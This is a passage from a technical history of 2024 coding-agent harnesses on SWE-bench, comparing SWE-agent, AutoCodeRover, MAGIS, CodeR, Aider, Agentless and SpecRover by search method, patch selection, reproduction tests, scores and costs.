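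The viewer results fit Jimenez and colleagues' earlier finding that Claude 2's score fell when its requests contained more code. SWE-agent solved fewer issues when the viewer showed the whole file than when it showed too little of it. But the best length may be specific to GPT-4 Turbo. On the 37 development issues, GPT-4 Turbo did better with 100 lines than with 200 under all four combinations of the other settings. Claude 3 Opus did better with 100 lines in two combinations and worse in the other two.

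Those trials also support shortening old observations, for which the evidence on Lite is weak. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.0 to 2.1 points higher with the shortened history in all four comparisons, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher in three out of four.

### How successful and failed runs went

GPT-4 Turbo usually started a successful run by trying to reproduce the bug. In 156 of the 286 successful runs on the full set, its first three commands created a file, wrote code into it and ran it. The tips included this step, so the model didn't come up with it by itself. From about the fifth turn, most runs alternated between editing code and running it.

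The model benefited from this in a run on pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint can warn about labels in comments that the user chooses, but it ignored labels made up entirely of punctuation, such as "???". GPT-4 Turbo wrote a file with two labels, ran pylint on it and got a warning about only one. It then changed the search pattern in pylint's code, ran pylint on the file again and got both warnings. With the retrieval baseline, it would have had to submit the new pattern without trying it. The fix passed the hidden tests, although its pattern differs from the developer's and might behave differently in cases that the tests don't cover.

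SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo was also better at finding the right files than the retrieval baseline with Claude 3 Opus. Its F1 score was 59%, compared with 45% for the baseline. This score is high only if a patch changes most of the files that the developer changed and few others. The two systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

Editing remained difficult. In 1,185 of the 2,294 runs, or 51.7%, the syntax check rejected at least one edit, and half of those runs had three or more rejections. The record was 33. Successful runs had fewer problems, but 113 of the 286 still included a rejected edit. (The paper gives this as 31.5%, but it is 39.5%.)

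GPT-4 Turbo had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting an edit accepted when it first attempted one. After one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%, and it kept falling with each further rejection. The model may have been getting stuck on its own mistakes, or the edits that failed repeatedly may have been harder.

The SWE-agent paper used GPT-4o to sort 248 unsuccessful runs on Lite into nine categories of failure, with the developer's fix for reference. In 52.0% of these runs, the model changed a reasonable place in the code, but its fix was wrong or too narrow. In another 23.4%, it got stuck in a series of failed edits. The remaining quarter includes all the runs in which the model never found the right file or the right place in it.

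These percentages are rough, because the authors checked GPT-4o's labels against their own on only 15 runs, where the two agreed 87% of the time. Still, GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent usually reached the relevant code and then failed to fix it, whereas the retrieval baseline had often failed to include any of the right files. Lite probably makes the search look easier than it is, because each of its fixes touches a single file.

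SWE-agent mostly fixed small bugs. For the issues it resolved on the full set, the developers' own patches added a median of two lines, compared with seven for all the issues. On Lite, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 26% of the Django issues but only 10% of the sympy issues. In *SWE-agent paper uses SymPy*, a thread on the sympy developers' mailing list, Meurer (2024) thought that the sympy issues in the benchmark leaned towards the more straightforward ones, where it is easy to check whether a fix is correct. Meurer found the result interesting but asked people not to let such programs open pull requests automatically, because too many of the fixes would be wrong and would waste the maintainers' time.

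### Longer runs and repeated runs

Successful runs averaged 15 turns, while failed runs that stayed within the $4 budget averaged 21. The paper compares the median for successes, 12 turns, with the mean for failures, which makes the gap look wider. GPT-4 Turbo resolved the issue in about 17% of the runs it ended itself with `submit`, but in only 20 (3%) of the 678 runs that reached the budget limit.

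Yang and colleagues therefore suspect that a larger budget would not raise the score much. The counts support this, since doubling the number of successes among the runs that hit the limit would have raised the score on the full set by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read the later turns of long runs and found that the model mostly kept adjusting the same piece of code and rarely went back to look for the cause elsewhere.

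Starting again from the beginning was much more productive than continuing. Over the six runs on Lite, the share of issues resolved at least once rose as follows:

| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved at least once | 17.94% | 23.89% | 27.35% | 29.67% | 31.33% | 32.67% |

Over six runs, GPT-4 Turbo produced a correct patch for 98 of the 300 issues (33%), compared with about 54 in any one run. The gains shrank from 18 new issues in the second run to four in the sixth, because many issues were resolved either in nearly every run or in none. If every issue had had the same 17.94% chance of being resolved in each run, six runs would have resolved about 69% of them.

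SWE-agent had no means of turning these extra successes into a higher resolve rate. It made one attempt per issue and submitted the result.

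## March to June 2024: searching by code structure and dividing the work

SWE-agent treated a repository as a collection of text files. Between March and June 2024, other groups built harnesses on methods from software engineering, a field that had studied automatic bug repair for years before GPT-4. These harnesses look up classes and functions instead of matching strings, or use tests to narrow down where a bug is. Two of them also divide the work among several roles, using the same model for each.

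### AutoCodeRover's layered search

Zhang and Fan built AutoCodeRover with colleagues at the National University of Singapore. The harness parses the repository's Python files into syntax trees, which record the classes in each file and the methods (functions) in each class. It can therefore return a complete method on request, while a string search finds only the lines where a name occurs.

The model has seven search commands:

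| Command | What the harness returns |
|---|---|
| `search_class`, `search_class_in_file` | The class's signature, which lists its methods without their code |
| `search_method`, `search_method_in_class`, `search_method_in_file` | The full code of the method |
| `search_code`, `search_code_in_file` | The matching code, with three lines either side |

A class can run to hundreds of lines, so the class commands return its signature and leave out the code inside the methods. The signature still shows the model which methods it could look up next.

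The search runs in layers. In each layer, the harness sends the issue and all the code found so far, and the model replies with the searches it needs, often several at once. The harness runs them, adds the results and prompts the model to judge whether it has enough code to understand the problem. If not, another layer begins, up to a limit of ten. If so, the model lists the places that probably need changing. A model that makes only one search may stop at the first method that looks relevant, but running every search the issue suggests could put too much code in the request, so Zhang and Fan chose layers as a compromise.

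The model then writes the patch in a separate stage. The harness fetches the exact code at the listed places and sends it to the model with the issue and the record of the search. If the patch has the wrong format, doesn't fit the code or contains a Python syntax error, the harness prompts the model again, up to three attempts. These retries correct only the form of the patch. The basic version of AutoCodeRover never runs the repaired program, so the model doesn't find out whether the fix works.

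The paper's worked example is django-13933, a small feature request. Django's `ModelChoiceField` class handles form fields in which the user picks from a list, and the requested change would include the submitted value in the error message for an invalid choice. GPT-4 Turbo first looked up this class and a related one, `ModelMultipleChoiceField`. It also suggested that a method called `clean` might do the checking.

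The search found no `clean` method in `ModelChoiceField`, but the class signature listed two methods that the issue doesn't mention, `to_python` and `validate`. The code from the related class showed how to include the rejected value in a message with the placeholder `%(value)s`. In the next layer, the model looked up the two new methods, found that `to_python` raised the error without including the value, and chose that method as the one to change.

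The patch-writing stage then inserted the value into the message with Python's `%` operator. The developer had passed the value to the error as a separate parameter, but both versions pass the tests. The model could find `to_python` only because it searched again after reading the first results, which the retrieval baseline doesn't allow.

### Similar scores at a sixth of the cost

With gpt-4-0125-preview, the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, AutoCodeRover resolved 57 Lite issues (19.0%) and 285 issues on the full set (12.42%). SWE-agent had resolved 54 Lite issues and 286 on the full set with the November snapshot. The scores are nearly equal, and the newer snapshot may have helped AutoCodeRover.

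AutoCodeRover averaged $0.43 and 37,000 tokens per Lite issue, compared with $2.51 and 245,000 tokens for SWE-agent. Of its 57 successes, 50 used fewer than 30,000 tokens each, while two-thirds of SWE-agent's successes used more than 100,000. AutoCodeRover presumably used fewer tokens because it needed only a few layers of search, while SWE-agent took about 20 turns and sent much of the earlier record again on each one.

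The two harnesses resolved 31 of the same issues. AutoCodeRover resolved another 26 and SWE-agent another 23, making 80 in all. Two runs of SWE-agent alone resolve about 72 issues between them, so luck accounts for much of the difference in which issues each harness resolved, and the total of 80 isn't strong evidence that the methods complement each other. Zhang and Fan found a weakness in AutoCodeRover among the 23 issues that only SWE-agent resolved. GPT-4 Turbo often called a search command that didn't exist, such as one for finding a file, and sometimes failed to choose a valid one after the error message.

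Zhang and Fan also ran AutoCodeRover three times and counted an issue as resolved if at least one run resolved it. This pass@3 score, which differs from a resolve rate, was 26.0% on Lite (78 issues) and 17.96% on the full set. Their manual check found only 51 of the 78 Lite fixes correct.

Even the best of the three runs often missed the code that needed changing. Zhang and Fan sorted the results for all 300 issues as follows:

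| Best result in three runs | Issues |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 78 |
| Changed all the right methods, but incorrectly | 88 |
| Changed the right file, but missed at least one of the right places | 60 |
| Changed the wrong file | 54 |
| No patch that could be applied | 20 |

Some of the issues in the last two rows named few classes, methods or files, so a search that begins with names has few places to start.

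### Using tests to find the fault

Spectrum-based fault localisation is an older technique that can supply names when the issue doesn't. It runs a set of tests, records which code each test executes, and gives a high score to code that failing tests execute more often than passing ones. Researchers have proposed several formulas for the score. A common one, Ochiai, gives a piece of code $s$ the score

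$$\text{Ochiai}(s)=\frac{f_s}{\sqrt{F\,(f_s+p_s)}}$$

where $f_s$ and $p_s$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute $s$, and $F$ is the total number of failing tests. Suppose one test fails. A method that this test and three passing tests execute scores $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5. A general-purpose function that 99 passing tests also execute scores only 0.1.

The technique needs at least one failing test. A newly reported bug usually doesn't have one, because the project's existing tests pass while the bug is present.

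In a second experiment, Zhang and Fan worked around this by giving AutoCodeRover the developers' tests for the fix. The harness used them to identify the five most suspicious methods and sent that list to the model before the search began. It also ran the full test suite on each patch and requested a new one if any test failed, up to three times. AutoCodeRover resolved 66 Lite issues (22.0%) this way, nine more than before.

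A real user would not have these tests, since developers normally write them along with the fix. The grader uses the same tests, so this harness could check its patches against them before submitting one. The 22% is therefore not comparable with ordinary resolve rates. It is better read as an estimate of what AutoCodeRover might gain from an ideal reproduction test. The gain of nine issues is modest and could partly be luck.

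Still, seven of the 66 were issues that none of the ordinary runs had resolved. In one of them, django-13964, saving an order to a database could erase the link to its product. The bug report illustrates the problem with two classes, `Product` and `Order`. Without the list of suspicious methods, GPT-4 Turbo searched for those classes, which belong to the user's example and not to the faulty code. With the list, it looked up the third and fifth methods, whose names best fitted the description. The third was `_prepare_related_fields_for_save`, where the developer had fixed the bug.

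### MAGIS: a team that already knew the files

*MAGIS* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness modelled on a software team with four roles. GPT-4 plays every role, with different instructions for each.

1. The Repository Custodian ranks files with BM25, then reads a summary of each and discards those that look irrelevant.
2. The Manager writes one task for each remaining file and makes up a Developer, with a job description, to carry it out.
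3. The Manager and the Developers hold a "kick-off meeting", in which they comment on the plan in turn. The Manager then writes the order of work as code, which the harness executes.
4. Each Developer chooses the lines to change and writes their replacements, and the harness generates the patch.
5. A Quality Assurance (QA) Engineer reads each change and either approves it or sends it back with comments, up to a set number of rounds.

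One meeting was about a Django bug involving quotation marks in database table names. A manager called Oliver CodeLead and two developers, "Django Database Specialist" and "Alex Rossini", agreed that the specialist should go first. They also promised each other regular check-ins, which aren't part of the procedure. The reviewer later sent Rossini's work back twice, and the combined patch passed the tests.

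MAGIS resolved 13.94% of the random quarter of SWE-bench, or 80 of 574 issues. Tao and colleagues call this an eight-fold improvement on GPT-4 alone, which had resolved 1.74%. The comparison is fair in that both tests supplied the names of the files to edit, but neither score measures how well the system would do if it had to find the files itself. The 13.94% is also not comparable with SWE-agent's 12.47% on the full set, because SWE-agent had to search for the files.

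MAGIS also used "hints", comments that people made in the project's discussion before the first attempt at a fix. Without them, its score fell to 10.28%, about six times the baseline. The paper identifies the model only as GPT-4, so part of the remaining gain could come from a newer snapshot.

Most of the improvement seems to come from producing patches that can be applied. The retrieval baseline produced such a patch for only 13.24% of the issues, compared with 97.39% for MAGIS. Of those patches, about 13% of the baseline's and 14% of MAGIS's resolved the issue. That comparison is somewhat unfair to MAGIS, because the baseline's few usable patches were for easier issues. But it suggests that having the harness write the patch file mattered more than the meetings did.

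The reviewer's contribution is less clear. Without the reviewer, called the QA Engineer, the system resolved 19 fewer issues when it had hints and nine fewer when it didn't. The reviewer can catch mistakes just by reading a patch. In one case it objected that a change to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, would run a clustering algorithm once, when the original ran it several times and kept the best result. The Developer revised the patch, which then passed. But on Lite without hints, the system resolved only two more issues with the reviewer than without it.

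On Lite, the hints raised MAGIS's score from 16.67% to 25.33%. The paper compares the 25.33% with SWE-agent's 18.00%, but SWE-agent had no hints, and without them MAGIS scored slightly lower than SWE-agent.

### CodeR: roles that follow a fixed plan

CodeR, a harness from Huawei and several universities, appeared in June 2024. *CODER* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines SWE-agent's editing commands with AutoCodeRover's searches and divides them among five roles. The Manager chooses a plan and submits the patch. The Reproducer writes a script that triggers the bug, using an example from the issue if there is one. The Fault Localizer lists suspicious code, the Editor changes it, and the Verifier runs the script and the project's existing tests.

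Each role can use only some of the commands, on the theory that a model chooses better from a shorter list. CodeR also stores its plans as task graphs, because models in free conversation might repeat the same steps or drift from the plan. These files specify what each role must do and which role takes over if it succeeds or fails. For example, if the Reproducer triggers the bug, the Fault Localizer goes next, and if it can't, the work goes straight to the Editor. The harness follows the graph, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it. At each handover, the next role gets a written summary of what the previous one did.

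Chen and colleagues designed four plans but used only two, to save money. One goes through all the steps once, and the other tries to fix simple issues directly. One of the unused plans would have sent the results of failed tests back for another attempt.

CodeR also offers a realistic version of the fault localisation that AutoCodeRover did with the developers' tests. The failing test is now the Reproducer's script, which needs no knowledge of the fix. The harness combines the Ochiai score with a BM25 score for the file:

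$$\text{Score}=\lambda\cdot\text{Ochiai}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{BM25}$$

Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.99, which gives the keyword score little weight. That score still breaks ties among the many lines that have the same Ochiai score because the same tests execute them.

The Reproducer wrote a working script for 140 of the 300 Lite issues, and 104 of those scripts ran some of the project's code. The table shows how often each method ranked the right function near the top for those 104 issues.

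| Ranking method | First place | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 6.6% | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| Keywords only | 12.3% | 34.0% | 43.0% |
| Both | 16.5% | 35.9% | 43.2% |

The paper stresses that adding keywords to the test results improved the ranking by more than 10 points. Adding test results to the keywords helped less, raising the share of issues with the right function in first place by four points and barely changing the share with it in the top ten. In 32 of the 104 issues, the right function wasn't on the list at all.

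### What CodeR's score shows

CodeR resolved 85 Lite issues, or 28.33%, at an average cost of $3.09. It used gpt-4-1106-preview, which had resolved 8 issues with the retrieval baseline and 54 with SWE-agent. All three results used the same model and test set, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons of the period.

CodeR's lead over SWE-agent is also too large to be luck, and it holds under different grading. In Chen and colleagues' own test environment, CodeR resolved 82 issues and SWE-agent resolved 50. *UTBoost* (2025) regraded the patches with extra tests and reports 26.67% for CodeR and 17.33% for SWE-agent.

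It is harder to tell which part of CodeR produced the gain, because Chen and colleagues ran their ablations on only 50 randomly chosen issues. The full system resolved 11 of these, compared with 5 without the separate roles and the task graph, and 7 without fault localisation.

If CodeR's results vary from run to run about as much as SWE-agent's, the difference between two identical runs on 50 issues would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 issues. The loss of six issues is then probably real, although the experiment removed the roles and the graph together and the reduced system also spent a third less. The loss of four issues could easily be chance. Only about 17 of the 50 issues would have had usable data from the tests, and it would be surprising if four of them had been solved only because of those data.

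Other researchers may not be able to repeat the CodeR experiment. The paper links to a GitHub page for its prompts, but *AGENTLESS* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a study of a later harness, lists CodeR among the systems whose source code had not been released. There is no good evidence that it was released later. CodeR's patches are available, which allowed *UTBoost* to grade them again. AutoCodeRover's code, patches and full record of exchanges with the model are all public.

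### Aider: a map of the repository and another try

Aider is an open-source program that programmers use from the command line to edit code with a model. It scored about the same as CodeR with a much simpler design. It has no team of roles and no search commands, and the model can't run commands itself. *How aider scored SOTA 26.3% on SWE Bench Lite* (Aider, 2024) describes a harness that mostly used the program's ordinary features and accepted every change the model suggested.

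The harness starts by sending the model a repository map, a compact summary of the code. To make it, Aider parses the code into syntax trees, works out which functions call which others, and lists the classes and functions that seem most relevant to the conversation. The model then names the files to edit, and the harness adds those files in full. The model chose the right file for 70.3% of the Lite issues.

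After each edit, Aider checks the code for syntax errors and similar faults. It also runs the project's existing tests. If either check finds a problem, Aider sends the error to the model, which tries to correct it. The hidden tests were used only for the final grading.

For the benchmark, an outer program accepted a patch as plausible if the edits had gone in cleanly, the syntax check found no errors and the existing tests passed. Otherwise it started again from the original code, switching between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for up to six attempts. If none of the patches was plausible, it chose the one with the fewest editing and syntax problems, regardless of the test results.

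| Attempt | Model | Patches submitted | Issues resolved | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 208 | 61 | 20.3% |
| 2 | Claude 3 Opus | 49 | 10 | 23.7% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 20 | 3 | 24.7% |
| 4 | Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 2 | 25.3% |
| 5 | GPT-4o | 11 | 2 | 26.0% |
| 6 | Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 1 | 26.3% |

Aider scored 26.3% by alternating between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and Opus supplied 13 of the 79 successful patches. In a separate run that used only GPT-4o, Aider scored 25.0%, or 75 issues. That figure is better for this history, which compares harnesses running the same model. Alternating between the models solved four more issues, but the difference could be due to chance.

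The 20.3% probably understates what GPT-4o could do in one attempt. It includes correct fixes only from the 208 patches that the outer program accepted the first time, with the other 92 issues scored as failures. Some of the discarded patches may have been correct, since a project can have failing tests before anybody edits it.

Aider's 26.3% and AutoCodeRover's 26.0% are not directly comparable, because Aider submitted one patch per issue and AutoCodeRover's figure is a pass@3 score. Aider's chart at first mixed the two kinds of score. On May 30, 2024, the project corrected the chart and also replaced a score for OpenDevin, another open harness, that had depended on hints.

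The existing tests filtered patches poorly because they couldn't show whether the reported bug was gone. Only 61 of the 208 patches accepted on the first attempt resolved the issue. Retrying still seems to have helped. SWE-agent resolved 55 Lite issues with GPT-4o, close to Aider's 61 on the first attempt but well below its 75 with GPT-4o retries.

### Finding the code and fixing it

Xia and colleagues compared where each harness edited the code with where the developer fixed it. In the table below, a patch gets credit if it changed every file, or every function, that the developer changed. These figures are only a guide, because a correct patch can change the code somewhere else.

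| Harness | Model | All the right files | All the right functions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | GPT-4 Turbo (November) | 47.3% | 23.3% | 2.67% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo (November) | 61.0% | 45.3% | 18.00% |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 Turbo (January) | 62.3% | 42.3% | 19.00% |
| CodeR | GPT-4 Turbo (November) | 67.0% | 52.3% | 28.33% |
| Aider | GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus | 69.7% | 50.0% | 26.33% |

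AutoCodeRover's structured search was no better than SWE-agent's string search at reaching the right code. Its advantage was the price.

CodeR edited the right functions in about 21 more issues than SWE-agent but resolved 31 more. SWE-agent resolved about 40 issues for every 100 in which it edited the right functions. At that rate, those 21 issues would have given CodeR only eight or nine more resolved issues. By this rough estimate, most of its lead came from writing better fixes once it had found the code.

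## July to October 2024: fixed pipelines and many candidate patches

SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover and Aider all let the model decide, at least in part, what to do next. In July 2024, Xia, Deng and colleagues at the University of Illinois released Agentless, which fixes the steps in advance. It prompts the model to find the faulty code, write patches and write tests, then runs the tests and chooses a patch by rule.

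By October, Agentless resolved 96 Lite issues (32.00%) with GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-05-13), at an average cost of $0.70. On Verified, it resolved 194 of 500 issues (38.80%). OpenAI's run in August, presumably of the earlier version, scored 33.2%. SWE-agent with GPT-4o resolved 55 issues on Lite and 116 on Verified.

### Who should choose the next step

Two of the three reasons Xia and colleagues gave for not letting the model choose its own actions were that tools are easy to misuse and that agents go off course. Each command has its own format, and a badly formed or badly chosen command wastes a request and can mislead later turns. Agents also have many possible actions and few checks on whether an action makes sense. A run can last 30 or 40 turns, which makes it hard for a person to find the one where it went wrong.

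Their third reason is that models are poor at discarding misleading information. An agent often begins by writing a script to reproduce the bug. If the script is wrong and the model relies on it, the mistake can affect every later step.

GPT-4 Turbo's failures partly support this. SWE-agent rejected some of its edits, and in AutoCodeRover it called commands that did not exist. But SWE-agent's ablations suggest that some of these failures came from badly designed commands rather than from the model's freedom to choose.

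Agent builders drew that conclusion. Yang and colleagues credited their results to simple commands and feedback designed for a language model. The loop also lets a model see that its fix has failed and try something else. *PatchPilot* (2025), a paper on a later harness, criticizes Agentless for lacking this ability. If no candidate passes the tests, Agentless can't revise the location, the patches or the tests.

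Both kinds of harness can run tests. An agent harness returns the output to the model, which can use it in later steps, while Agentless uses the output to discard patches without showing it to the model.

### Narrowing the search from files to lines

Agentless looks for the faulty code in three steps, each with less code to consider than the last.

1. GPT-4o receives the issue and an indented list of the repository's folders and files, and names the most suspicious files. The October version adds a search by embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, after GPT-4o has ruled out irrelevant folders.
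2. The harness reduces each chosen file to a skeleton, which keeps the headers of classes and functions and leaves out the code inside the functions. GPT-4o names the classes and functions worth examining.
3. The harness sends the full code of those classes and functions, and GPT-4o names the places to edit. It does this four times with some randomness, which gives four sets of locations.

The table shows how often the locations the developer edited remained after each step on Lite. Rows marked "not used" are alternatives that Xia and colleagues tested for comparison.

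| Method | True location still included | Average lines left | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files: GPT-4o's choice alone (not used) | 78.7% | 3,221 | $0.02 |
| Files: embeddings alone (not used) | 70.3% | 3,622 | $0.04 |
| Files: both combined | 81.7% | 3,424 | $0.06 |
| Functions: from skeletons | 58.3% | 698 | $0.02 |
| Functions: from complete files (not used) | 53.7% | 778 | $0.15 |
| Lines: each of the four sets | 48–50% | 165–213 | $0.07 for all four |
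| Lines: straight from the files (not used) | 47.0% | 208 | $0.18 |

GPT-4o found the right functions slightly more often from skeletons than from complete files, even though the complete files contained everything in the skeletons. Xia and colleagues think the length of the input was the cause. The difference is only 14 issues, but Claude 2 also did worse when the retrieval baseline sent it more code. Skeletons cost far less to process than complete files.

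The most damaging step is narrowing from files to functions, which drops the true location in 70 of the 300 issues. Agentless never repeats the search, so it can usually fix those bugs only if a different edit also works.

### Ten patches for each set of locations

For each set of locations, the harness sends GPT-4o the issue and the code around those locations (the July version includes ten lines on either side). GPT-4o replies with search-and-replace edits, a format that Aider already used. An edit quotes a piece of the existing code and gives the code that should replace it. The invented fix for an empty list from the start of this history would look roughly like this:

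```
file: stats/mean.py
search:
def mean(values):
    total = sum(values)
replace:
def mean(values):
    if not values:
        return 0.0
    total = sum(values)
```

The harness finds the quoted text in the file and replaces it with the new lines. GPT-4o doesn't have to count lines, but it must quote the old code exactly.

GPT-4o writes ten patches for each of the four sets, 40 in all. The first patch for each set uses greedy decoding. The others use a temperature of 0.8, which makes the model's choices more random so that the patches differ.

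Keeping the four sets of locations separate seems to have helped. Agentless resolved 96 issues when it used the sets separately, 88 with 40 patches from a single set, and 85 when it merged the four sets into one request. The merged request included the true location in 56% of issues, more often than any single set, but it was also about twice as long.

These gaps of 8 and 11 issues aren't conclusive. Two identical runs of SWE-agent could plausibly differ by about six issues. Nobody has published a similar estimate for Agentless, though choosing from 40 patches should make its score somewhat steadier.

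### Writing a test for the reported bug

The project's existing tests can't show that the reported bug is gone, so the October version also has GPT-4o write up to 40 reproduction tests per issue from the issue text.

Each test has to print "Issue reproduced" if the bug is present and "Issue resolved" if it is not, with a third message for any other problem. The harness runs the tests on the unrepaired code and discards those that don't print "Issue reproduced". It then keeps the most common of the remaining tests.

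One example comes from sqlfluff, a program that checks database queries for bad style. (It isn't one of the 12 projects in the main benchmark.) Its rule L060 recommends the function `COALESCE` over `IFNULL` and `NVL`. The warning always mentioned both `IFNULL` and `NVL`, and a user wanted it to name only the one in the query. The reproduction test checks a query that contains both functions and expects two warnings, one for each.

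Agentless also runs the project's existing tests on the original code and lists the ones that pass. GPT-4o then removes any test that a correct fix might have to break, such as one that expects the old wording of the warning.

### From 40 candidates to one submission

Suppose Agentless has written 40 patches for the sqlfluff issue. The counts below are invented to show how the selection works.

| What the patches do | Number | Existing tests | Reproduction test |
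|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a syntax error or don't fit the file | 3 | – | – |
| Break an existing test | 9 | Fail | – |
| Name `IFNULL` in every warning | 11 | Pass | Fail |
| Change the warning in some other wrong way | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Name the function in the query, version A | 8 | Pass | Pass |
| Name the function in the query, version B | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Name the function in the query, three other versions | 3 | Pass | Pass |

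The harness first removes the three unusable patches. It then runs the existing tests on the other 37 and keeps those with the fewest failures. In this example, 28 patches have no failures, so the harness discards the other nine.

The harness then runs the reproduction test, which eliminates 13 patches and leaves 15. Eleven of the eliminated patches always mention `IFNULL`, so they produce the wrong warning for `NVL`.

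The harness chooses among these 15 patches by majority vote, counting identical patches without using GPT-4o. It first normalises the patches so that trivial differences don't split the vote. To do this, it parses the old and new code into syntax trees, turns the trees back into code with standard spacing and no comments or documentation, and compares the results. Version A has eight votes, version B has four and the others have one each, so the harness submits version A.

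Without the reproduction test, the patch that always names `IFNULL` would have won by 11 votes to 8, even though 15 of the 28 patches were correct. Normalising doesn't group together fixes that do the same thing but are written differently, so a common mistake can get more votes than a correct fix that GPT-4o writes in several ways.

If all 28 patches had failed the reproduction test, the harness would have discarded the test result and chosen among all 28 by vote. Aider had instead submitted its first plausible patch without comparing it with others.

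### What the additions after July brought

The first version of Agentless resolved 82 Lite issues, or 27.33%, at $0.34 per issue. It did not use embeddings to find files. It merged four samples of locations into two sets and generated 21 patches for each set. It had no reproduction tests. Both versions used the same snapshot of GPT-4o, so their scores are a direct comparison of the two harnesses.

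| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate patches per issue | 42 | 40 |
| Resolved with majority vote alone | 78 | 77 |
| Resolved with existing tests added | 82 | 81 |
| Resolved with reproduction tests added | – | 96 |
| At least one correct candidate | 123 | 126 |
| Average cost per issue | $0.34 | $0.70 |

The October version did better than the July version only when it used the reproduction tests. Its improved file search and separate location sets increased the number of issues with a correct candidate patch by only three, which could easily be chance. The separate sets may have helped by producing unusual but correct patches that voting would pass over but a reproduction test can select.

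Most of the extra cost also came from testing. Of the additional $0.36 per issue, $0.26 went toward choosing among the patches, and nearly all of that was spent writing reproduction tests.

Xia and colleagues also tried the July version with one patch per issue, written with greedy decoding. It resolved 70 issues (23.33%) for $0.11 each. This is perhaps the best evidence for their side of the argument, because GPT-4o resolved 15 more issues than it did in SWE-agent, with no tests, no second attempt and without seeing any command output. The retrieval baseline also used a single patch and cost about the same, but it resolved only eight issues with GPT-4 Turbo. Part of that difference may be due to the model, but nobody seems to have published a GPT-4o score for the baseline.

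### The correct patches that the harness did not choose

At least one of the 40 candidate patches was correct for 126 of the 300 issues, a pass@40 score of 42.0%. A perfect rule for choosing among these patches would have resolved 30 more issues than Agentless did.

The majority vote alone picked a correct patch in 77 of those 126 issues, or 61%. Adding the existing tests raised this by only four issues, to 64%, but cost only a cent per issue. Adding the reproduction tests as well raised it by another 15, to 76%.

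Agentless resolved 80 issues when it generated one greedy patch for each of four sets of locations per issue. The score rose with more candidate patches but levelled off at around 40 per issue. Xia and colleagues explain that later patches can seldom change which patch wins the vote.

If GPT-4o has a 5% chance of writing a certain correct patch on each attempt, that patch appears at least once among 40 candidates 87% of the time, but it gets an average of only two votes. Doubling the number of candidates doubles that average, but it also doubles the average for a more common wrong patch. A rare correct patch can win only if tests remove the wrong patches that have more votes.

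### Why faulty tests still helped

The reproduction tests were often wrong. Agentless found a usable test for 213 of the 300 issues, meaning one that reported the bug on the original code. When Xia and colleagues ran these tests on the developers' own fixes, only 94 (44%) reported that the bug was gone. They put this down partly to vague issues, which may not contain enough information to check a fix. (The harness itself never had access to the developers' fixes.)

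Agentless's test filter rejects the true fix more than half the time, but a faulty test prevents Agentless from solving an issue only when it rejects a correct patch that would have won the vote and accepts another candidate. If the test rejects every candidate, the harness ignores it. A faulty test also can't worsen the result when no candidate is correct, as in 174 issues.

A good test can help more often, because before Agentless used reproduction tests, it chose a wrong patch for 45 of the issues where it had a correct candidate. Good tests may also have been more common for issues with a correct candidate, since a clear description makes a bug easier both to fix and to test for. The gain of 15 is a net figure, so bad tests may have led Agentless to choose wrong patches for a few issues it had previously fixed.

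Most of the gain came from the first attempt at a test. When GPT-4o wrote one test per issue, it produced 100 usable tests, and Agentless resolved 90 issues. Writing up to 40 tests per issue more than doubled the number of usable tests, but Agentless resolved only six more issues. The number of tests that the developer's fix passed hardly rose after about five attempts.

The tests also seem to have changed which bugs Agentless could fix. In July, Xia and colleagues noticed that other harnesses did worse on issues containing a complete code example that triggers the bug than they did on average. This was surprising because many agents start by trying to reproduce the bug. The October version of Agentless did well on these issues, presumably because GPT-4o could turn the example directly into a test.

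### SpecRover: returning the failure to the model

*SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) describes a successor to AutoCodeRover, from the same group, that uses reproduction tests in a different way. A model reviews each patch and explains what is wrong with it.

SpecRover starts by writing a reproduction test. It then searches the code in layers, as AutoCodeRover does. For each function retrieved, the model also writes a short description of how that function should behave once the bug is fixed. These descriptions are meant to connect the issue, which usually describes a fault in the program as a whole, to the patch, which changes particular functions.

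The model then writes a patch, and the harness runs the reproduction test on both the original and the patched code. A reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, receives the issue, the test, the patch and the output of both runs. The instructions warn that the test and the patch may both be wrong. If the reviewer rejects the patch, the harness sends its explanation back to the model for another attempt.

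The paper illustrates this with a bug in scikit-learn. A user compared two lists of letters, and the program crashed because it tried to convert the letter "b" into a number. The function `check_array` tried this conversion in two places, but the first patch fixed only one. The reviewer saw the same error after the patch and pointed out that the code still tried to convert the array later. The next patch fixed both places. Agentless would have discarded the first patch and needed one of its other candidates to cover both conversions by chance.

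A second example shows why the reviewer checks the test as well as the patch. In sympy, a derivative had the wrong value for an attribute called `kind`. SpecRover wrote a correct patch, but its test compared the attribute, which is an object, with a piece of text, so no patch could have passed. The reviewer identified the mistake, rejected the test and approved the patch. The bad test would not have made Agentless discard a correct patch either, because Agentless ignores a test that rejects every candidate, but Agentless would not have identified the error in the test.

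Approved patches still have to pass the project's existing tests. If any fail, SpecRover starts again, up to three times. Sometimes a correct fix has to break an old test, for example by changing the arguments a function takes, so the harness keeps the rejected patches. If no patch passes, the model picks the one that best addresses the issue.

### How good the reviewer was

SpecRover produced a reproduction test for 119 Lite issues. The table compares the reviewer's decisions on those issues with the results of the benchmark's hidden tests. "Accepted" means the reviewer approved both the patch and the reproduction test, so a case like the sympy one counts as not accepted.

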